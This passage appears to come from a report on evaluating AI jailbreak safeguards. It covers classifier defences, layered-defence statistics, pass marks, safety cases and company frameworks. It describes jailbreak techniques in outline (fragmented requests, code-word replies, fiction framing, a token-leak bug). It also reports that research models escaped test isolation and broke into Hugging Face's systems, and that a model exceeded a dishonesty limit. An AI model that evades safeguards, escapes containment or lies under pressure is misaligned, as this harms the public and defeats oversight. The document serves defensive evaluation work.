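Anthropic has published most of these figures for one family of defences. In January 2025, Sharma and colleagues described classifiers built from a "constitution", a plain-language list of rules about allowed and forbidden content. They had a language model write example requests and replies under each rule, then translated and paraphrased the examples and disguised them as jailbreaks. They used the results to train an input classifier and an output classifier.

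Testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get a prototype to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with up to $15,000 on offer for a jailbreak. None got it to answer all ten in even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical to deploy.

One reported jailbreak that looked universal came from a programming error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply. Testing the classifier alone would have missed the error, because the classifier had worked.

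The researchers also measured what each layer contributed, using a sample of the testers' prompts. A model without safety training gave a sufficiently detailed harmful answer about 16% of the time. This fell to 14% with refusal training, 2% when an input classifier was added, and 0.5% when an output classifier was added as well. The 16% figure is low, probably because testers had changed the questions so much to get past the classifiers. The safeguards therefore account for only part of the final 99.5% failure rate, since about 84% of the prompts would have failed without them.

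To make a more practical version, Sharma and colleagues expanded the list of harmless content and used a smaller model for the classifiers. They tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on over-blocking. Under one limit, the refusal rate could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

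With this version, the jailbreak success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which is too few to rule out chance. The increase was more noticeable on chemistry questions. Running the model cost 23.7% more.

The 3,000 hours of human attacks provide little evidence about this version, because the testers had attacked the prototype. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a guarded model to the public for a week. The 339 participants who got past at least one of its eight questions had more than 300,000 chats with it. Anthropic judged that one of these participants had found a universal jailbreak.

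Cunningham and colleagues developed the successor, described in January 2026, by studying the attacks that still worked. Some scattered the pieces of a harmful request through harmless-looking material. Others had the model reply in code words, which a classifier that reads only the reply cannot interpret. The researchers therefore built an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the request.

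This design caught more attacks but used 50% more compute than the earlier one, so the researchers put a classifier that needed less compute in front of it. The first stage has to be sensitive, because anything it misses never reaches the second. It can raise many false alarms, since an alarm only triggers a second check. In the final version, the first stage was a probe that passed about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The system then combined the two scores to decide whether to block.

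The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it made the guarded model answer more than five of eight questions with at least half as much detail as an unguarded model.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Refusals of real traffic | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
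| Two-stage system | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system with probe | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The cost clearly fell, and Anthropic puts the final system's overhead at roughly 1% of the cost of running the model. The gain in security is less certain because the counts are small. If the final system and the earlier design were equally vulnerable, there would still be about a 15% chance that the final system had at most one of their 14 combined vulnerabilities. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the questions and rewards changed between tests. Nobody in the programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but outside experts did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

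Anthropic also reports that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% in the 2025 study to 0.05%. The drop is about a third if the baseline is instead the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for their own version of the earlier design. The final system refused slightly more traffic than the two-stage system but used an eighth as much compute.

### Why miss rates cannot simply be multiplied

Most security advice recommends several layers, so that one can catch what another misses. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that "nobody says what a layer is worth".

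Suppose two layers each miss 10% of attacks. If their errors are independent, the second layer misses 10% of the attacks that get past the first, so together they miss 1%. If the same attacks pass both, together they miss 10%, and the second layer adds nothing. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the general formula for two layers that check the same prompts:

share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

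where p₁ and p₂ are the shares that each layer misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses. For two layers that each miss 10%, this comes to 1% + ρ × 9%. A correlation of only 0.3 raises the combined miss rate to 3.7%, nearly four times what multiplication predicts.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured such combinations on 560 AI agent actions that a safeguard should have blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of them. If their errors were independent, 1.1% of the actions would get past both judges, but 5.2% did. One of these judges did much better when paired with fixed rules that matched patterns in the text. The rules missed 13.4% on their own, and the pair missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

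Yang also found that a layer's own accuracy is a poor guide to what it adds. An extra pack of rules reduced the rule set's misses by 20% but caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. Using judges from different companies helped only a little.

How testers count referrals to a human can matter as much as the choice of defence layer. One judge referred 47 of the 560 actions for human review. It missed 1.4% of the actions if referrals count as catches and 9.8% if they don't. A blue team should count referrals as catches only if someone is available to review them.

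Cunningham and colleagues found a similar benefit from mixing different kinds of defence. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human attackers, a probe's scores correlated less with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other. The probe and classifier together let through fewer attacks than the two classifiers did. Timm and colleagues likewise recommend independent checks on the request, the model's reasoning and the reply, plus monitors on internal signals.

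These measurements all used fixed attacks, and a mixture of defences may be much weaker against an attacker who adapts. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven safeguards with a program that took each one into account. Without any safeguard, the attack succeeded 74% of the time. Five of the seven left the rate at 72% to 75%, a sixth reduced it to 65%, and the seventh, a separate classifier, reduced it to 3%. Only one of the seven gave much protection against this attack, so the number of layers does not show how well a system is defended. The target was an old open model with weak safety training, and the figures may not carry over to current systems.

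Testers can measure a combination of layers in three ways. Attacking each layer separately shows which goals an attacker could reach past each one, but a different prompt may be needed for each layer. Sending the same prompts through every layer, and recording every verdict even after one layer has blocked, gives the correlation used in the formula. Testers have to attack the assembled system to find out what a real attacker would achieve, because a prompt then has to get past all the layers at once, and one layer may change the text that the next one receives. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiments, estimates from single layers were lower than the assembled system's attack success rate wherever the test was precise enough to distinguish the two.

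Testers can then switch off one layer at a time and repeat the attacks. If the success rate hardly changes, that layer may not be worth keeping.

Over-blocking needs the same treatment, because a harmless request is refused if any layer blocks it. Two layers that each block 0.5% of harmless requests together block between 0.5% and 1%. With more layers, the total can become very high. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated from single-layer results that their full stack would refuse 60% of harmless test requests, but it refused 83%.

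### The safety margin

A classifier scores each request, and the blue team sets the threshold score at which the system blocks a request. A lower threshold blocks more disguised attacks, but also more harmless requests that resemble them. Anthropic deliberately blocks an extra band of requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin". It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

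In the earlier example of a chatbot that receives 1,000,000 requests, a wider margin might raise the share of harmful requests caught from 95% to 99% and over-blocking from 0.5% to 5%. The classifier would then stop four more harmful requests and block about 45,000 more harmless ones, or more than 11,000 for each extra harmful request stopped. That would be far too many to keep a car price secret, but it might be justified if one of the four requests would have helped someone make a biological weapon.

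The margin also affects how testers should count successes. Anthropic argues that many jailbreaks get past the classifier only for requests inside the margin, where little harm is likely. The distinction is reasonable, but a developer can abuse it by deciding after a successful attack that the request was harmless. Testers should therefore label each goal as harmful or marginal before the attacks begin, and report the two success rates separately.

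Fable 5's biology classifier shows how a wide safety margin restricts users and how a blue team can narrow it. Anthropic launched the model in June 2026 with almost all biology requests blocked. When the classifier flagged a request in Anthropic's own apps, a less capable model answered instead. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release of the whole model by weeks or months.

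Over several weeks, the company rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the 7 August revision reduced biology-related handovers to the weaker model by about 85%. Fable 5 could now explain lab results and symptoms, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

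In its announcement, Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally flags harmful and dual-use research (work that could help or harm), but it gives no attack success rate for either version. FAR.AI's leaderboard can't supply a rate for the new classifier, because its researchers tested the model in July, when the older, broader classifier was still running.

A fall in blocked requests can also come from a change in the rules. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards in the company's coding tool. Part of the reduction comes from Anthropic's decision to let the model look for software vulnerabilities, which it had previously restricted. To measure how much the classifier itself improved, testers would have to score the old and new versions on the same requests under the same rules.

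### Testing a fix on new attacks

Suppose the dealership's blue team retrains the classifier on the short story about a car salesman, and that jailbreak stops working. The classifier may have learned to recognise prices in fiction, or it may have learned to recognise only stories about car salesmen. To find out which, testers need the original prompt, the same trick in other forms (a film script, a song, a story in French), and jailbreaks that don't involve fiction. They also need harmless stories about salesmen, because the easiest way to stop the attack is to block every story about a salesman.

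After the June 2026 suspension, Anthropic reported that a new classifier blocked the technique that led to the suspension in over 99% of cases, but also flagged more harmless coding requests. This result doesn't show how well the classifier handles other techniques. An attack's underlying trick often still works in a new form after developers block the exact prompt. Timm and colleagues expected developers to have blocked the exact prompts from published attacks, so they adapted most of those attacks instead of copying them.

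Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a filter that looks for improbable strings of text. It blocked every prompt that ended in a fixed string of gibberish, but none of the 100 prompts that an attack program had written in fluent English. A blue team that tested the filter only on the gibberish would have reported a perfect defence. A strong classifier held their first attack to a 3% success rate, but the rate rose to 19% in a second attack, in which a language model rewrote its own failed prompts. The second attack had only a thirtieth of the first's search budget.

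There are two good ways to test a defence on attacks it did not see in training. Sharma and colleagues held back 5,681 attempts that used techniques not used to generate their training data. Cunningham and colleagues split the attacks by person and tested only on those from people whose attacks were never used in training. Splitting by person matters because attackers repeat their tricks, so two prompts from one person may be nearly the same attack.

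Even then, information can leak from the test into the design. Cunningham and colleagues used the test results to choose how much weight to give the probe and the classifier. Equal weights did almost as well, so the effect was probably small here. A blue team that makes dozens of such choices will fit its defence to the test, so it should keep a final set of attacks that it uses only once.

A set of recorded attacks also can't show how attackers would adapt to the new defence, so people need to attack the repaired system itself. Anthropic reported that a low-overhead monitor slightly outperformed, on held-out attacks, a separate classifier with about 25% overhead, but it warned readers not to take the result at face value before adaptive red-teaming.

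### Results with and without safeguards

A low attack success rate can mean that the safeguards work or that the model doesn't know enough to help. FAR.AI's *Mind the Mitigation Gap* argued in 2025 that companies should therefore publish both what a model can do without safeguards and how often it helps attackers when safeguards are in place.

The researchers illustrated this with four models of the time. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated the models' dangerous knowledge from chemistry questions mild enough to get past the filters. They then rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests.

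| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

A jailbreak or theft of o1 would have done more damage than one of Gemini 1.5 Pro because o1 knew much more chemistry, even though the two models look equally safe in the last column. Chemistry knowledge alone is also not enough to compare how dangerous the models were, because GPT-4o knew about as much as o1 but was far more willing to help.

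Anthropic releases one model as both Mythos and Fable, which makes it easier to compare the model with and without safeguards. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers with chemical and biological weapons, so much depends on the safeguards. Fable 5's results on cybersecurity tests show what an ordinary user gets while the safeguards work. It performed about as well as the older Claude Opus 4.8, because its classifiers passed most of those tasks to that model.

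Publishing both also shows how often the safeguards block harmless questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how outside testers struggled to score Fable 5. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the testing firm Vals AI measured 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5's safeguards had blocked. When the firm counted those questions as failures, the score fell to 55.56%, which means the safeguards blocked well over a third of a harmless science exam. The same change in scoring moved the firm's overall index by only 0.22 percentage points, so the problem was almost invisible in the average.

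According to the article, a score measured with safeguards describes "a moving target", because Anthropic can retune its classifiers at any time. It retuned them for biology within two months of the launch, while the underlying model stayed the same. Testers therefore need to record the date and classifier version with any result measured with safeguards, and repeat the measurement after every change. A result measured without safeguards remains valid for as long as the model is in use.

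## Where should the pass mark be set?

The dealership's managers allow attacks to succeed on at most 1% of goals, though they could just as easily have chosen 0.5% or 3%. The choice hardly matters for car prices, but a developer whose model could help someone make a weapon needs a reason for its number. The developer first has to decide what the number should measure.

### Five kinds of pass mark

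| Pass mark | Example | What it rewards | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rate | Attacks succeed on at most 1% of goals within 100 attempts | Fewer successes across the whole test | A rare attack that works every time |
| No worse than the previous version | The new version's rate is no higher than the old one's | Safeguards that hold steady or improve | Whether the old version was good enough |
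| No universal jailbreak within a stated effort | Experts find none in 100 hours | Stopping attacks that open up a whole subject | Single dangerous answers; attackers better than the testers |
| Minimum cost to the attacker | Finding a jailbreak costs at least $10,000 | Making attacks expensive to discover | Free copies once someone publishes one |
| Zero tolerance | No confirmed success on the gravest goals | Caution where one success is too many | Failures too rare for the test to find; over-blocking |

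A fixed rate is easy to state and check, but it counts every successful attack equally. If two of the 200 goals are far more dangerous than the rest, a system that fails on only those two still meets a 1% mark.

Comparing a new version with the last one is easier still, because the developer doesn't need to know what rate is safe. FAR.AI complains in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that developers have usually described their safeguards by comparison with earlier versions, which shows whether a model has improved but not whether it is secure. The comparison also needs a margin for chance, and the margins can compound. If each version's attack success rate may be a tenth higher than the last one's, ten releases can multiply the rate by 2.6. Each successful attack on a more capable model may also do more damage, so the risk can rise even if the rate doesn't.

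The industry consortium MLCommons compares each system's safety with and without jailbreaks. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, sent 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, first plainly and then inside known jailbreaks. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. They call the difference, 7.57 percentage points, the Resilience Gap.

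A weak system can have a small gap. A model that gives unsafe replies to 30% of plain requests and 31% of disguised ones has a gap of one point, while a model that goes from 1% to 6% has a gap of five points but is much safer under attack. Three of the five larger models in the benchmark had negative gaps, because they gave fewer unsafe replies to jailbreaks than to plain requests. These models may have been robust, failed to understand the disguised requests, or refused anything that looked like a jailbreak, harmless or not. Because "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe", Maple and colleagues want readers to look at capability scores as well.

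The gap does have one advantage over a fixed rate, because some of the judge's errors cancel out. If a judge recognises 90% of unsafe replies and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, a fixed rate includes those false alarms, while the gap only shrinks to 80% of its true size. This works as long as the judge's error rates are the same for plain and disguised requests, which is doubtful because judges tend to be less reliable on replies to jailbreaks.

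A pass mark of "no universal jailbreak in 100 hours" focuses the blue team on the attacks that would help a serious attacker most. A system can still pass if an attack gets only one very dangerous answer from it. Under FAR.AI's definition, it can also pass if an attack works on 70% of a domain's goals, because a universal jailbreak has to work on at least 75%.

A minimum cost for finding a jailbreak means little unless it is compared with an attacker's budget. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* considers novices who have up to $30,000. FAR.AI's lower bound for the two best-defended models is about $14,000, so it doesn't show that finding a jailbreak would be beyond such a novice's budget. Attackers can also use a published jailbreak for free.

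How strict zero tolerance is depends on the number of attempts in the test. A system that fails once in 10,000 attempts has a 90% chance of passing a test of 1,000 attempts and a 37% chance of passing one of 10,000. A developer could therefore make the mark easier to meet by testing less. To prevent this, the rule has to fix the number of attempts, and it then amounts to a very low fixed rate.

### Working back from harm

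A developer can also start from the amount of harm it would accept and calculate the attack success rate that follows. The expected number of added harmful events per year is

attackers per year × share of attackers who succeed × chance that a success leads to an added harmful event.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people a year attack the system and that a successful bypass has a 2% chance of leading to a harmful event that would not otherwise have happened. If every attacker succeeded, there would be 1,000 × 0.02 = 20 such events a year. If the developer tolerates 0.1 events a year, or one a decade, it can let at most 0.1/20, or 0.5%, of attackers succeed.

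Attackers can try more than once. If each makes 100 independent attempts, the chance per attempt, p, has to satisfy

1 − (1 − p)^100 = 0.005,

which gives a p of about 0.005%, or one in 20,000. By the rule of three, testers would need about 60,000 independent failed attempts to support a rate that low.

The next table changes one guess at a time.

| Changed guess | Share of attackers who may succeed | Highest success rate per attempt |
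|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| 10,000 attackers a year instead of 1,000 | 0.05% | 0.0005% |
| 0.2% chance of harm instead of 2% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Tolerance of 0.01 events a year instead of 0.1 | 0.05% | 0.0005% |
| 1,000 attempts per attacker instead of 100 | 0.5% | 0.0005% |
| Each attacker's attempts all succeed or all fail | 0.5% | 0.5% |

An error in the number of attackers, the chance of harm or the tolerance changes the permitted share in proportion, and the effects of several errors multiply. If the developer has overestimated both the number of attackers and the chance of harm by a factor of three, the permitted share should be 4.5% instead of 0.5%. If it has underestimated both by the same factor, the share should be about 0.06%. The last row shows that assuming attempts are independent changes the permitted rate per attempt by a factor of 100 by itself.

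The calculation also assumes that each attacker has to find a jailbreak independently. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak, nearly all of the attackers can succeed, and the expected harm rises to 20 events a year. At that rate, the expected harm reaches the whole year's tolerance in less than two days. A pass mark before release can't guard against this, so a developer also has to limit how long a published jailbreak keeps working.

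These guesses are so rough that the result is accurate to within an order of magnitude at best. Writing them down still helps, because anyone who thinks 0.5% is too strict or too loose can point to the guess they dispute.

Unlike the other inputs, the tolerance is a decision, and companies avoid publishing it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. None expressed its tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI came closer than most by putting figures on severe harm (thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars), but it did not state what probability of such harm it would accept.

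### From red-team hours to added risk

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, published in May 2025, presents one for a hypothetical AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The argument relies on measuring how long the safeguards delay an attacker, rather than on an attack success rate. The delay must be long enough to make most attackers fail or give up.

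The developer first has experts write a set of harmful requests that covers the likely route to harm. Red-teamers then try to get the model to answer them, in any order and with any wording. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's answer). This produces a curve for each red-teamer, showing the total number of requests fulfilled over time.

When a red-teamer would have lost their account during the test, the developer tells them and adds time to their total instead of banning them, because banned testers would find fewer jailbreaks. A second team works out how much time to add by measuring how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks.

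Experts also estimate how an attacker's chance of causing harm grows with the time they invest, both without the assistant and with an unguarded version. Suppose that an attacker with the unguarded version makes Q requests a day, and that getting r requests past the safeguards takes an extra E(r) days. The model assumes that

chance with safeguards after r/Q + E(r) days = chance without safeguards after r/Q days.

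In other words, safeguards delay the attacker's progress but don't otherwise change it. If the attacker would have needed 30 days and the safeguards cost another 40, the attacker gets equally far in 70 days. The added risk per year is then

attempts per year × damage per success × (average chance with the guarded assistant − average chance with no assistant),

where the averages take into account how long different attackers keep going.

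Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people attempt an attack each year, and that 90 give up after 30 days while ten continue for 120. With no assistant, each of the ten has a 1% chance of success and the others have none, so the expected number of successes is 0.1 a year. With an unguarded assistant, each of the 90 has a 1% chance and each of the ten has a 10% chance, so the expected number is 0.9 + 1.0 = 1.9 a year.

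Now suppose safeguards make every step take twice as long. In 30 days, an attacker gets only as far as a user without safeguards gets in 15, when the chance of success is 0.1%. In 120 days, the attacker gets as far as a user without safeguards gets in 60, when the chance is 3%. The expected number of successes is 0.09 + 0.3 = 0.39. The safeguards cut the added risk from 1.8 successes a year to 0.29, which is still nearly three times a tolerance of 0.1.

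The developer compares the result with a threshold called T, the largest expected harm it will accept. T could be a number of deaths per year or an amount of financial damage. The paper doesn't propose a value. It suggests that the developer translate the risk levels in its own safety policy into numbers, so that a dangerous model with safeguards poses no more risk than a less capable model would without them.

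### The premises and the one-month rule

The conclusion that the added risk stays below T depends on several premises.

| Premise | Evidence in the example |
|---|---|
| The model adds serious risk only by helping novices along one known route | Experts' reading of capability tests |
| The test requests resemble what those novices would ask | Expert judgement |
| The tested safeguards are a fair or cautious stand-in for the released ones | Only the timing of patches differs, and experts think that novices gain nothing from the difference |
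| The red-teamers are more skilled than novices, and as well equipped and motivated | The developer hires for skill, pays large sums for success and gives testers no shares in the company |
| The model behaves in the test as it will in use | Models seem unable to fake safe behaviour reliably enough to survive testing |
| The time that bans cost an attacker is not overstated | A separate, well-paid team; experts adjust for illegal methods that it can't try |
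| The risk model overstates the danger, now and if the safeguards suddenly fail | Expert judgement of its assumptions and inputs |
| The developer corrects a dangerous deployment within one month | Its own written policies |
| The risk forecast for the coming month is below T | The risk model |
| The safeguards stay in place | Written policies; no outsider seems likely to remove them |

Test results go out of date, so the developer has to be able to correct a deployment. Far more people search for jailbreaks after release than before it, and they share what they find. The developer therefore keeps its red team working after release and lets it search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets. When the forecast risk approaches T, the developer has to improve the safeguards or restrict access before the risk reaches T.

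How fast the developer has to act depends on how quickly harm follows a breach. In the paper's simulation, attackers still need time to finish after a universal jailbreak becomes public, and the risk takes three months to reach T. A one-month response is therefore fast enough there and leaves the developer up to two months to notice the problem. The paper calls the choice of one month arbitrary. If a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days, a month would be far too slow.

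The simpler calculation with 1,000 attackers gave a margin of less than two days because it assumed that harm immediately follows a bypass. Most of the difference between two days and three months comes from the assumption that attackers work slowly. That assumption may be reasonable for a novice trying to make a pathogen, but less so for someone who only needs working malicious code.

### Where the argument is weakest

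The one-month rule depends on a promise from the developer. Gleave, whose organisation tests models for several developers before release, says that when outsiders report a jailbreak, developers set their own timetables for updating safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act at all. Stelling and colleagues gave no company more than half marks for its written commitment to halt development or deployment when safeguards fall short. The rule can't work for a model with downloadable weights, because the developer can't take back the copies.

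The restriction to novices is another weak point. It makes the red-team premise plausible, since professional testers are surely better at jailbreaking than a lone beginner. But the case then covers only models that would not seriously help anyone more capable. For a model like Mythos 5, which without safeguards could also help well-resourced attackers, the developer would need a second argument and would have trouble hiring a red team clearly more skilled than those attackers.

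In the simulation, a published jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt an attack. In reality, news of an easy method might attract more attackers. If the number of attempts doubled, expected harm would double too, and the risk would reach T sooner.

The premise about the model's behaviour in tests needs fresh evidence for every model. The paper bases it on the models of early 2025, which seemed unable to keep up a pretence through safety testing. A developer can't assume the same of a much more capable successor.

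Several of the premises rest only on expert judgement, including the estimates of how many people attempt an attack and how often they succeed. Red teaming cannot make those estimates more precise. The paper calls the risk model a toy with highly uncertain inputs and recommends erring on the side of caution, but it also warns that too much caution leads to false alarms that burden companies needlessly.

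Even so, the example has an advantage over a bare success rate, because a critic can dispute each premise separately and see how the answer changes.

### xAI's limit of 1 in 20

Few companies have published a number for their safeguards. xAI, which makes the Grok models, did so in its *Risk Management Framework*, dated 20 August 2025. The framework required xAI's system to answer fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted queries" before deployment. The queries came from an internal set of biology and chemistry questions that xAI had developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that xAI and the AI company Magic rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most other companies.

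xAI didn't publish the number of questions, the number of attempts at each or how it judged the answers, so readers lack most of what they need to interpret the condition. The set also contained harmless questions, but xAI put no limit on how many of those the system could refuse.

Above all, xAI didn't specify whether the limit applies with or without jailbreaks. In FAR.AI's tests of the later Grok 4.5, the model gave a harmful answer to about 4% of plain requests, even with ten tries at each, but to at least 75% of the requests in a domain with a universal jailbreak. On questions like FAR.AI's, the same model could meet the limit if jailbreaks are excluded and exceed it fifteenfold if they are included.

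The limit is also loose. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker would be more likely than not to succeed within 14 attempts. In the invented example with 1,000 attackers, the permitted rate per attempt was 0.005%, a thousand times lower.

Four months later, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) repeated the condition word for word. It also repeated a plan to add more thresholds, but added none for misuse. It allowed for cases where the benefits of a release outweigh the risks a benchmark identifies, such as giving a model with strong hacking skills to trusted defenders.

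xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force since 30 June, no longer includes the limit of 1 in 20. The company now promises to proceed only if it judges the risks "acceptable", after allowing for a safety margin. It describes a broader process than before, which includes estimating the probability and severity of harm and using expert red-teaming as additional evidence. xAI may still use the old limit internally, but outsiders can't tell what result would make it hold back a model.

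### Why publish a number at all?

The best argument for a plain public number is that people can see when a company misses it or drops it. Stelling and colleagues make this point about explicit risk tolerances in general. Without one, a company still accepts some level of risk through the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders have trouble working out what that level is. Anyone can compare xAI's three frameworks and see that xAI dropped its limit, but nobody could notice a similar change at a company that had only ever promised "appropriate" safeguards.

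xAI's August framework also required a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure. About a week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, whose model card listed a rate of 71.9%. The limit was very lenient and the test may have little bearing on serious risks, but readers could see at once that the model had exceeded the limit.

Most companies describe their safeguard requirements only in words. According to Stelling and colleagues, Anthropic's standard for one tier of models was that realistic attackers should be "highly unlikely" to get dangerous information consistently. This resembles a ban on universal jailbreaks but specifies no number of hours or dollars. Meta aimed to reduce risk to "moderate levels" but didn't define "moderate". Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) criticised the lack of measurable thresholds.

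Stelling and colleagues go further and write that no company had set a measurable threshold for its safeguards. This seems to contradict xAI's 1 in 20. They quote other parts of the same framework, so they may have thought the condition too poorly specified to count.

Publishing a number also increases a company's legal risk. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own safety framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promises a rate below 5% and measures 6% has plainly broken its promise, but it could dispute this if it had promised only "acceptable" risk. A law like this may therefore encourage vague promises unless it also requires specific ones.

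### Using competitors as the yardstick

The harm calculation includes only *added* events, so its result depends on what attackers could do without the model. If a competitor's poorly guarded model offers the same help, the chance that a bypass leads to an added event might fall from 2% to 0.2%. The permitted share of successful attackers would then rise from 0.5% to 5%.

Stelling and colleagues found clauses at both OpenAI and Anthropic that allow this kind of reasoning. Under Anthropic's policy at the time, the company "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer released similar capabilities without equivalent safeguards. This reasoning is sound for one company, but if every company follows it, each can cite the others to justify weakening its own safeguards.

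FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards also compares a model with its competitors, but does so to raise weak defences. Timm and colleagues argue that it is difficult to say exactly how robust a model has to be, but much easier to set a minimum. Their minimum is that a model should resist readily available attacks that other developers' models already resist. Version 1.0 covers chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, plus cyberattacks. It requires that no known or easily discovered combination of its listed jailbreak techniques reliably gets usable help. In the accompanying tests, "reliably" means on at least 75% of a domain's goals.

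A model that fails the standard is vulnerable to attacks that existing, publicly described defences would have stopped, so its developer can't claim that the problem is unsolved. But Timm and colleagues state that passing doesn't guarantee security. A model that passes may still fall to attacks that adapt to its replies, which Version 1.0 leaves out, or to techniques that aren't on the list.

A minimum based on competitors' defences also can't be higher than those defences, so if the whole industry were careless, a poorly defended model would pass. The standard doesn't limit over-blocking either, so a model that refused every chemistry question would pass in chemistry. These weaknesses are acceptable in a minimum standard, which FAR.AI suggests governments could require when they buy AI systems. They would matter much more if a developer presented a pass as sufficient reason to release a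 dangerous model.

### A common standard for biology

The research organisation GovAI took on the harder question of when safeguards are adequate. In June 2026 it published *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, which makes seven recommendations:

1. Report results on shared benchmarks, separately for each category of biological risk, along with the over-blocking rate.
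2. Report in a standard way how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards, and how the model performs when they do.
3. Judge the safeguards of each major version of a deployment, since one model may have different safeguards on different platforms.
4. Specify how the requirements tighten as a model becomes more helpful for biological misuse, even within one risk tier.
5. Report how new findings lead to a reassessment.
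6. Give vetted researchers special access as models become more useful to science.
7. Add oversight wherever those researchers get weaker restrictions.

Several of these would fill the gaps in xAI's condition. An average answer rate of 5% could mean 5% in each of ten categories, or 50% in one category and 0% in the other nine. Separate results for each category would show which, and the over-blocking rate would show how often the safeguards block legitimate requests.

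The fourth recommendation follows from the harm calculation. If a new model doubles the chance that a successful bypass leads to harm, from 2% to 4%, the share of attackers allowed to succeed falls from 0.5% to 0.25%. A developer that keeps the same pass mark for both models accepts twice the risk from the new one.

GovAI also outlines composite "safeguard levels", which would combine the evidence on a deployment's safeguards, including access controls and monitoring after release. Evaluators could use these levels to judge whether a deployment is adequately protected against a particular kind of attacker. A single success rate can't show that the same safeguards might be enough against a lone novice but not against a well-funded group.

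## How do test results enter the release decision?

Suppose the dealership's testers measure an attack success rate of 1.4%, which fails the 1% pass mark, two days before the launch. The testers can't stop the launch themselves. They write a report, somebody checks it, and a manager decides whether to postpone the launch or go ahead anyway. The pass mark has little effect if the manager can ignore it without explaining why to anyone.

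The large AI companies describe their own versions of this procedure in published safety frameworks, which explain how they test for severe risks and respond to what they find. The frameworks are fairly detailed about testing but often vague about who can refuse a release.

### Who decides at OpenAI

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership, which also has to think about revenue, can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

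The framework grades dangerous capabilities. A model that reaches "High" can't be released until its risks are "sufficiently minimized", and one that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development. Attack success rates are evidence of whether the safeguards are good enough, but people still have to interpret what "sufficiently minimized" means.

In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). A month earlier, models in an internal hacking test had escaped their isolation and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so a check just before public launch would have come too late.

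*Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published that November, describes three stages, with a safety review of the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), summarises the checks.

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main checks |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in an isolated environment | OpenAI's strongest models try to break out of the isolation; monitors watch every run |
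| Internal deployment | Employees, for real work | Tests of whether the model evades security limits; replays of past coding sessions; the same misuse classifiers as for the public |
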